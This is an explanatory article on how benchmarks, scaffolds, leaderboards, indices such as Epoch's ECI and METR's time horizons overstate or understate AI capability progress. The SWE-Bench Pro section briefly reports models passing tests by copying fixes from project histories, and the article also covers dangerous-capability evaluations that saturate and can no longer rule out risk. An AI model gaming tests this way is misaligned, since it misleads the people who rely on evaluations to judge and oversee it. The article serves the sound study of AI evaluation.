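# How public evidence overstates and understates progress in AI capabilities

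## What public evidence of AI progress consists of, and how it can mislead

Public evidence of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is whatever people outside the companies that build AI systems can use to judge how capable those systems are and how fast they are improving. Most of it concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Much of the evidence is scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare systems. The rest comes from company announcements, outside tests, trials on real work and economic figures. All of this evidence is indirect, and it can overstate or understate a system's capability, which means what the system can do under the best practical conditions, whether or not anyone has measured it.

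ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model in the autumn of 2026. Astra's best score was 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. At the same maximum effort setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so longer thinking doesn't explain the gap.

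The difference was the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks (ARC Prize uses the word "harness"). The standard scaffold carried forward only what Astra wrote in its notes. The other kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. Choosing a scaffold is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

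The 99.9% score is the better measure of capability, since OpenAI already uses both features in its own products. The lower score is still useful because every company's model can take the test on the same terms. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI based its announcement of an era of artificial general intelligence on the higher score. ARC Prize makes no such claim, and points out that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world. So 99.9% can be about right for the games and still mislead someone who treats it as a measure of general intelligence.

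### Who produces the evidence

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Companies that build models | Attracting customers and investors, documenting safety tests |
| Leaderboards | Academic groups, start-ups, non-profits | Ranking models for buyers and researchers |
| Independent tests | Research organisations, government institutes, commercial testers | Checking developers' figures, answering questions developers leave alone |
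| Demonstrations | Developers and researchers | Proving that something is possible |
| Field trials | Employers and researchers | Finding out whether AI can do or speed up real work |
| Economic figures | Companies, statistical agencies, market analysts | Accounting and policy, with AI progress as a by-product |

Developers know their models best and have the most to gain from a high number. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and found repeated descriptions of benchmark results as marketing material, along with a complaint that companies have little reason to look hard for weaknesses in their own scores. Outside testers have in some cases measured lower performance than the developer reported, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes. (HAI is Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.)

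A demonstration shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe an experiment in which the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Someone who heard only about Firefox would probably think the model more reliable than it is, and someone who heard only about Chrome might dismiss a real danger.

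Different kinds of evidence can also support different conclusions about the same models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026, its two highest-scoring models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But when Hong (2026) gave them tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people. The benchmarks may overstate what AI can do, or the economic figures may understate it because businesses take time to reorganise around a new tool.

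### From the model to the reader

A reader's impression of AI capabilities depends on five choices: which model testers run, how they elicit its abilities, which tasks they give it, which results get published, and how summaries condense those results. Each choice can make AI look more or less capable than it is.

Test results can mislead when the model tested differs from the one the public uses or from the developer's best. Stanford HAI recounts that in 2025 critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants of its Llama 4 model to raise its leaderboard ranking, which Meta disputed. A score earned that way overstates the ability of the model that the public gets. Where a developer's strongest model is unreleased, outsiders test a weaker one and underestimate how far the technology has come. Sometimes it isn't clear which model answered. Anthropic put filters in front of Claude Fable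 5 that intercepted questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and a tester could either accept a refusal or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports how this choice affected results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second with Opus filling in, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Neither score isolates Fable 5's ability, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts filtered questions as failures even if Fable 5 could have answered them.

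The gap in Astra's scores came from elicitation. A typical way for a test to understate a model's capabilities is to use a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning between moves. Results overstate capabilities when they depend on conditions that hardly any user could match. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test. Whether spending that much counts as "practical" is a judgement call, and the answer changes as computing gets cheaper.

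Benchmark tasks can overstate a model's ability by being too easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. Tasks can also understate ability by adding unrelated requirements. About a fifth of the benchmarks that the paper reviews require answers in a structured format, and a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong may get no credit.

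Public evidence also depends on which results people choose to publish. A developer overstates its model's capabilities if it runs twenty tests and announces only the five most flattering results, or if it tries many versions and reports only the top result (best-of-N). Missing results can also understate progress. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the test questions are secret and Anthropic insisted on keeping users' prompts for 30 days. If Fable 5 would have scored highest, its absence made the best available AI look weaker than it was.

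A summary can badly mislead even when every number in it is correct. Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) describe an office test at Epoch in which six models each got 11 realistic tasks, with roughly the background a new employee would have, one attempt per task and no human help. The two leading models in that October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the graders' checklists. Summarising this as "AI can do two-thirds of the job" would overstate the result, since Hong and colleagues judged that every piece of work would have needed revision or been thrown away, and the models may have met mostly the easier items. "AI failed at everything" would understate it. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, precisely because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and removing tasks that models can already do lowers the average score.

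A single index can also hide a model's weakness in a particular area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an early ECI result in which Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose between them by overall score would have picked the weaker model for programming.

### Level and trend

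An error in how capable AI looks today need not be an error in how fast it is improving. The level is how capable systems are at one moment, and the trend is how fast that changes. A published score equals the true score plus an error, so the change in published scores equals the true change plus the change in the error. Suppose that true performance on some benchmark rises by 10 points a year:

| | True score | Score with a constant 10-point inflation | Score with inflation that grows by 3 points a year |
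|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Year 2 | 50 | 60 | 53 |
| Year 3 | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| Rise per year | 10 | 10 | 13 |

The constant inflation gets every level wrong and leaves the trend alone. The growing inflation starts from an accurate level and adds 3 points a year to apparent progress. By the third year it has distorted the level by only 6 points, less than the constant error does, yet anyone who extends the line into the future will do worse with it. (All of this assumes a scale with room at the top. Near 100% a benchmark reaches saturation, where scores no longer separate the best systems and the arithmetic breaks down.)

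A shrinking understatement makes progress look faster than it is, just as a growing overstatement does. This may affect the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional did. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the newer models also had stronger scaffolds. If better scaffolds were already practical when the first agents were tested, then 2.5% was too low, and part of the rise only corrects that understatement. Measuring how much would require running the old models in the new scaffolds.

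On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI found that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compression switched on. The gain from Sol to Astra is about 49 points with the official scaffold and about 62 with those features on. Comparing Sol's official-scaffold score with Astra's best score gives a gain of 87 points. These differences are rough, because Sol's scores come from the public games and Astra's from a partly secret set, but mixing the set-ups clearly produces a much larger apparent gain than using either one throughout.

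### Bias, random error and construct validity

The errors described so far are biases, which push results in a consistent direction. Random error can push them either way. A model that answers 65% of a certain kind of question correctly in the long run will usually score somewhat above or below 65% on any particular hundred. The standard error, a measure of the typical miss, is nearly 5 points for a hundred questions and half that for four hundred. More questions and repeated runs reduce random error but not bias, so a model that has memorised the answers will look just as good on the tenth run as on the first.

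It can be hard to tell which kind of error affects a result. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a little reasoning, though more reasoning would be expected to help. Low effort may actually hurt its performance, or chance may have played a part. ARC Prize's table can't distinguish the two because it has only one score per setting. Epoch's index now handles chance more explicitly. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%. A lead with a probability of only 72% is weak evidence. Both probabilities could still mislead if many of the underlying benchmarks share a flaw.

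A benchmark can give repeatable scores and still not measure the ability its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Eriksson and colleagues cite a medical imaging model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition.

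*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested indirectly whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for, by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measured separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a new model could appear less biased mostly because its reasoning improved.

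The agreement between model rankings on reasoning and knowledge tests may have a more benign explanation. Developers who spend more on training tend to improve both abilities at once, so the rankings would agree even if each test measured exactly what it should. Either way, gains on five differently named benchmarks are not five independent pieces of evidence.

### How common the faults are

In the broadest count, Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most of the papers could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. Just 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Fewer than 10% used complete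 real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the papers, all the questions came from datasets chosen because they were readily available, and in another 27.0%, some did.

These shares are approximate. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and a count of academic papers gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as the few that companies quote at every launch. The well-known benchmarks may not be much better, though. Eriksson and colleagues cite an audit of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance. The rest of their review catalogues what can go wrong, but it is less useful for judging how often it does, because they selected studies that criticise benchmarks.

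Few checks are more recent. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

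## Tests that run out of range

A benchmark can measure models well only over a limited range of ability. Below that range they fail nearly every task and above it they pass nearly every task, so in both places a large change in capability makes little difference to the score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a formula much like the ones exam designers use:

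score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on a common scale. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, controls how sharply scores rise around that point. It is high when all the tasks are about equally hard and low when they run from easy to very hard. With α = 1, the formula gives these scores:

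| C − D | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain over the previous step (points) | | 3 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

If the best models improve by exactly one unit a year, their scores rise by 23 points in the year after they reach 50%, then by 15, 7 and 3, and a chart of the scores seems to show progress nearly stopping. Error rates are less misleading in this region, because the step from 95% to 98% removes more than half of the remaining mistakes, as does the step from 73% to 88%.

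Random error also makes leads harder to detect near the top of a test's range. On a test of 200 questions, a one-unit lead in the middle of the range (73% against 50%) is nearly five times the standard error of the difference. The same lead at the top (98% against 95%) is only about 1.7 times the standard error, too small to rule out luck by the usual statistical convention.

### Progress hidden at the floor

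At the bottom of the range, the same curve makes scores understate progress and then overstate it. A model that moves from −4 to −3 has improved as much as one that moves from 0 to 1, but on a 50-task benchmark it solves only one or two more tasks. A few more steps of the same size take it to 50%, and observers start to call the progress a breakthrough. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

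All-or-nothing scoring widens the range of ability over which models score near zero. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore barely changes the score for a long time, then raises it sharply.

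Models can go from the bottom of a test's range to the top quickly. Mantell and Stewart give the example of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that the best models could barely beat at first. Six months later, they were winning more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty. Their ability could have jumped suddenly, or it could have grown steadily through the part of the range where small gains raise the win rate sharply. To find out, a tester could give partial credit for progress through the game, or try an easier test of the same skills, and see whether those scores jumped too.

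### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to count the benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. They took 60 text-only benchmarks, many of them from the reports that developers publish with new models, and compared the best and fifth-best scores on each. If Δ is the gap between those two scores and SE is the standard error of the gap, their saturation index is

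S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²)

The index is 1 when the two scores tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By that rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) were highly saturated, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9.

The 48% figure depends heavily on an unusual choice. Akhtar and colleagues replaced each test's number of questions with its square root, so that the tiny standard errors of a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions wouldn't dominate the results. A 400-question test then counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.84 with the square root and 0.03 with the real number of questions. When the researchers reran their analysis with the real numbers, only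 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking by saturation barely changed, with a correlation of 0.92. So the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't account for how close the leading models are to the maximum score, so five models that all score around 30% can produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and their definition of saturation excludes it, but their formula doesn't. The distinction matters because stagnation can end. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite the first ARC-AGI test as a case where a new type of model could spread the scores out again.

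Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference alone could be due to chance, but age still predicted saturation after the researchers accounted for other properties. Smaller tests were more saturated, partly because the index rises with the standard error, which is larger when a test has fewer questions.

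Several features expected to protect tests from saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones, and multilingual tests seemed more durable mainly because they were newer. Tests curated by experts, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping the questions private didn't help prevent saturation either, and they advise benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Secrecy is also mainly meant to keep models from memorising the answers, so a private test has still worked if it saturates because models got better at the task.

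### Noise ceilings

The formula assumes that a capable enough model can score 100%, but faulty tasks and wrong answer keys often make that impossible. A benchmark's noise ceiling is the highest meaningful score given those faults.

SWE-Bench Pro shows how low a test's ceiling can be. In this benchmark, AI agents change real software projects, and hidden tests check the results. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark with a contamination problem. In July, after an audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

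An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each flagged task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

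Most of the faults make correct solutions fail. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, some instructions leave out a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer, and some point towards the wrong behaviour. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, the highest possible pass rate would be about 70%. But the best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high.

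A model could pass a broken task in several ways. Some of the hidden tests are too thin and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers picked this fault as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. A model might also guess an unstated requirement, or remember the project's actual fix from its training data. Some models copied the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a commercial tester, had already dropped the benchmark after finding solutions taken from the projects' records of past changes. A score of 60% on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore well understate a model's ability, while a score of 80% must include some passes on broken tasks.

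Ignoring a noise ceiling can badly distort an estimate of capability. On a test with a ceiling of 70%, a model that scores 68% passes 97% of what it can fairly pass. With α = 1, that places the model 3.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% would place it less than one unit above.

Wrong answer keys are harder to spot than broken software tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. At first it seemed to have missed several more. When the researchers consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every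 such case. The original answer key would have understated Astra's ability and might have made the disputed problems look like the hardest in the set.

Rechecking only the answers that a model appears to get wrong can inflate its score, because wrong answers that the key marks as correct are never caught. That risk is small in TheoPhysEval, where the answers are numbers that a model is unlikely to match by chance. Chandra and colleagues also found higher pass rates than some other physics benchmarks report, even though their own problems seemed more advanced to them, and they cite recent work suggesting that some of those benchmarks are graded inaccurately. If so, some of AI's apparent weakness at physics came from faulty grading.

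The best model has almost no room left to improve on TheoPhysEval, but the test still separates weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Even a score of 98% covers only part of a physicist's job, because someone has already found each question worth asking and turned it into a definite calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents are much worse at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to a more tractable one when the first proves too hard.

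### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Since each benchmark covers only a short stretch of ability, anyone who wants to follow progress over several years has to join benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues do this with the same formula. Imagine three tests, each with α = 1:

- An old model scores 50% on the easy test and 12% on the medium one, so the medium test is two units harder than the easy one.
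- A newer model scores 88% on the medium test, which puts it two units above that test and four above the old model. It scores 50% on the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty equals its capability.
- The newest model has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, one unit better again.

The newest model is therefore five units ahead of the oldest, although the two were never scored on the same test. The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval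 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference in capability between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI's ECI uses this method with a scale that is easier to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

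In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's September trend line gives about 168 for that date, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval is almost exactly 174, so the score was surprisingly high but did not show that the trend had changed. The comparison is also rough because Epoch has since switched the index to a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of each model's capability. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

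Combining tests into one index doesn't remove the problems with very low and very high scores. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them. A score of 100% corresponds to infinite capability in the formula, so some ways of fitting it require the analyst to "clip" perfect scores to slightly lower ones. With α = 1, clipping to 99% places the model 4.6 units above the benchmark, and clipping to 99.9% places it 6.9 units above, but the analyst can't tell from the scores which is right. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, finds that this choice affects the new index.

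### Whether the units are equal

The ECI's arbitrary zero is harmless. It matters more that ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as ten points further down. If they don't, a rise from 6 to 14 points a year is not good evidence that AI progress has sped up.

The equal spacing comes from the logistic curve, which analysts choose largely because it is simple and conventional. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. For example, models that score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% are evenly spaced on the logistic curve. On the S-curve of the normal distribution, the last step is about 30% smaller than the first, so the same scores show progress slowing down. Scores alone give only the order of the models, and to measure the distances between them an analyst has to assume a particular curve and use it for every benchmark. The Mohs scale of mineral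 hardness has the same limitation. Diamond (10) scratches corundum (9), which scratches topaz (8), but the step from corundum to diamond is several times larger than the step from topaz to corundum.

The supply of benchmarks can also distort the scale. People design new tests to distinguish between current models, and many tests from 2024 onwards concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are especially strong. As the index includes more of these tests, its measure of "general capability" shifts towards what the newest models do best, which could account for part of the acceleration. Epoch AI looked for the same break in other measures and found it in some. But those measures include an index made up entirely of mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizon, which is based largely on software tasks, so they may share the bias.

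Even a scale with equal units would measure only how well models do on benchmarks. Doubling the odds of a correct answer might make a model slightly more useful in one job and much more useful in another, where its work has no value until it is reliable.

Several conclusions hold despite these objections. A model that beats another across dozens of tests is very probably better at that kind of work, whichever curve the analyst prefers. A single number per model also predicts benchmark results fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Gaps of very different sizes can also be compared safely. The gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (126 to 150) is bigger than the gap from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 (150 to 153) on any reasonable curve. Forecasts of scores on a named benchmark are safe too, and anyone can check them later. The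 ECI has clearly risen faster since September 2024, but the claim that AI itself is now improving more than twice as fast also requires equal units, an assumption that can't be tested from the scores.

### Why a saturated test cannot rule out danger

Safety decisions often depend on an upper bound on a model's ability, which low scores can provide. If a model keeps failing simple tasks in a dangerous field, even after testers have worked hard to help it succeed, it probably can't manage difficult ones. AI developers have used this argument to justify releasing their models.

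The argument fails once a test saturates, because a high score gives only a lower bound on ability. With α = 1, models that are four, six and eight units above a benchmark's difficulty would score 98%, 99.8% and almost 100%, and a handful of faulty questions would make them indistinguishable. A model that passes all 50 tasks in a test could still fail up to about 6% of tasks of the same kind, and its score sets no upper limit on what it can do with harder ones. A full score on a quiz about laboratory methods doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, only that the quiz can no longer be used to rule this out.

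When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had maxed out the tests the company had used to show that earlier models were below its next danger threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. They probably knew the model's weaknesses better than any benchmark could show, but outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's staff on whether its product is safe to sell.

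Noise ceilings can give false reassurance. If a third of the answer key for a dangerous-skills test is wrong, a model that has mastered the skill will score only about two-thirds, and its developer may report in good faith that it still fails a third of the time. Akhtar and Reuel are most worried about tests that are both flawed and saturated, because regulators may conclude from them that a question about AI's abilities is settled. They also warn that governments that write fixed lists of benchmarks into their rules often can't update the lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

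Harder tests can again set an upper bound on what models can do, at least for a while, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours means paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models may catch up before the test is ready. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment from the research organisation METR, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Trials that compare people working with and without AI measure the real danger more directly, but they can take months, and developers may release a stronger model in the meantime. Unsolved problems have no answer key to leak and leave plenty of room for scores to rise, but each can be used only once because later models may have read the solution.

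## Measuring long tasks when few exist

METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours, which are easier to interpret than a percentage or an ECI score. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. A later version, retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and reports that time horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

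### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would (for one hour and four hours it is two hours).
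2. The model attempts each task six times, in a scaffold that METR has chosen using a separate small set of tasks. A program scores most of the work, and people review any runs that look like cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

If p is the chance of success and t is the task's length, the curve is

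ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

This is the logistic curve from the previous section, with human time as the measure of difficulty. Each model has its own fitted values of a and b. With b = 0.69, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour and succeeds on 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean an AI has a 50% chance on every task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

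A different curve can nearly match the logistic curve on short tasks but give very different predictions for long ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model that has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. With a 50% horizon of four hours, such a model would succeed on 84% of one-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks, while the logistic curve gives 80% and 20%.

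### When a model passes nearly everything

To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Imagine a suite of ten tasks, two each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, with b fixed at 0.69. The best-fitting horizon is then the one at which the curve predicts the number of passes that the model actually got:

| Tasks passed | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
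| Estimated 50% horizon | 4 hours | 6.6 hours | 11 hours | 21 hours | 51 hours | No upper limit |

Going from five passes to six multiplies the estimate by about 1.6, going from eight to nine multiplies it by about 2.5, and a tenth pass removes the upper limit. The suite has no task longer than 16 hours, so the estimates of 21 and 51 hours depend on the curve keeping the same shape beyond that length. Adding two 32-hour and two 64-hour tasks would reduce this sensitivity. Going from nine passes to ten would then raise the estimate only from about 18 hours to 29.

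METR's real suite is much bigger, but it has few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new horizon estimates generally fell within the old intervals. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the larger suite nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

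The resulting estimates are very uncertain:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR (2026) gives the Opus 4.5 figures in a note on the method's limitations and explains that the intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a program draws random samples from the existing tasks and repeats the calculation on each. A sample that leaves out most of the long tasks the model failed will give a very high horizon. Cotra (2026) gives the Opus 4.6 figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but declines to take the central estimate literally, despite working at METR. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein, also of METR: "When we say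 the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The order of the three models is more reliable than any of the individual horizons, even though the intervals overlap. The models were tested on much the same tasks, so an unrepresentative selection would tend to push all three estimates in the same direction.

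A shortage of hard tasks can hide progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours, and infers that the model's 50% horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. Three tasks are weak evidence, though, because a model that succeeds on only 30% of such tasks would complete at least two of three about a fifth of the time.

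Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. METR judged the results consistent with an advance roughly in line with the trend, and some information from Anthropic supported that view. But because the tests couldn't set an upper bound, the results would have looked much the same if the model had been well above the trend.

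In November 2026, METR released a new suite with much longer tasks, described in the assessment by Kinniment and colleagues. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If so, the old suite's 16-hour limit had been hiding a lot of progress.

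### Errors in the human times

The hours on METR's chart depend on how accurately it timed people doing the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. According to Cotra, this happens more often with long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

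METR thinks its timings probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires come to each task with little background. A task timed at two hours would take a freelancer or new employee about that long, but someone who already knows the project would probably finish sooner. Reading an eight-hour horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work therefore overstates what the model can do.

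Another error makes horizons too short. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up, so tasks look quicker than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported ten hours could be anything from about four to 23.

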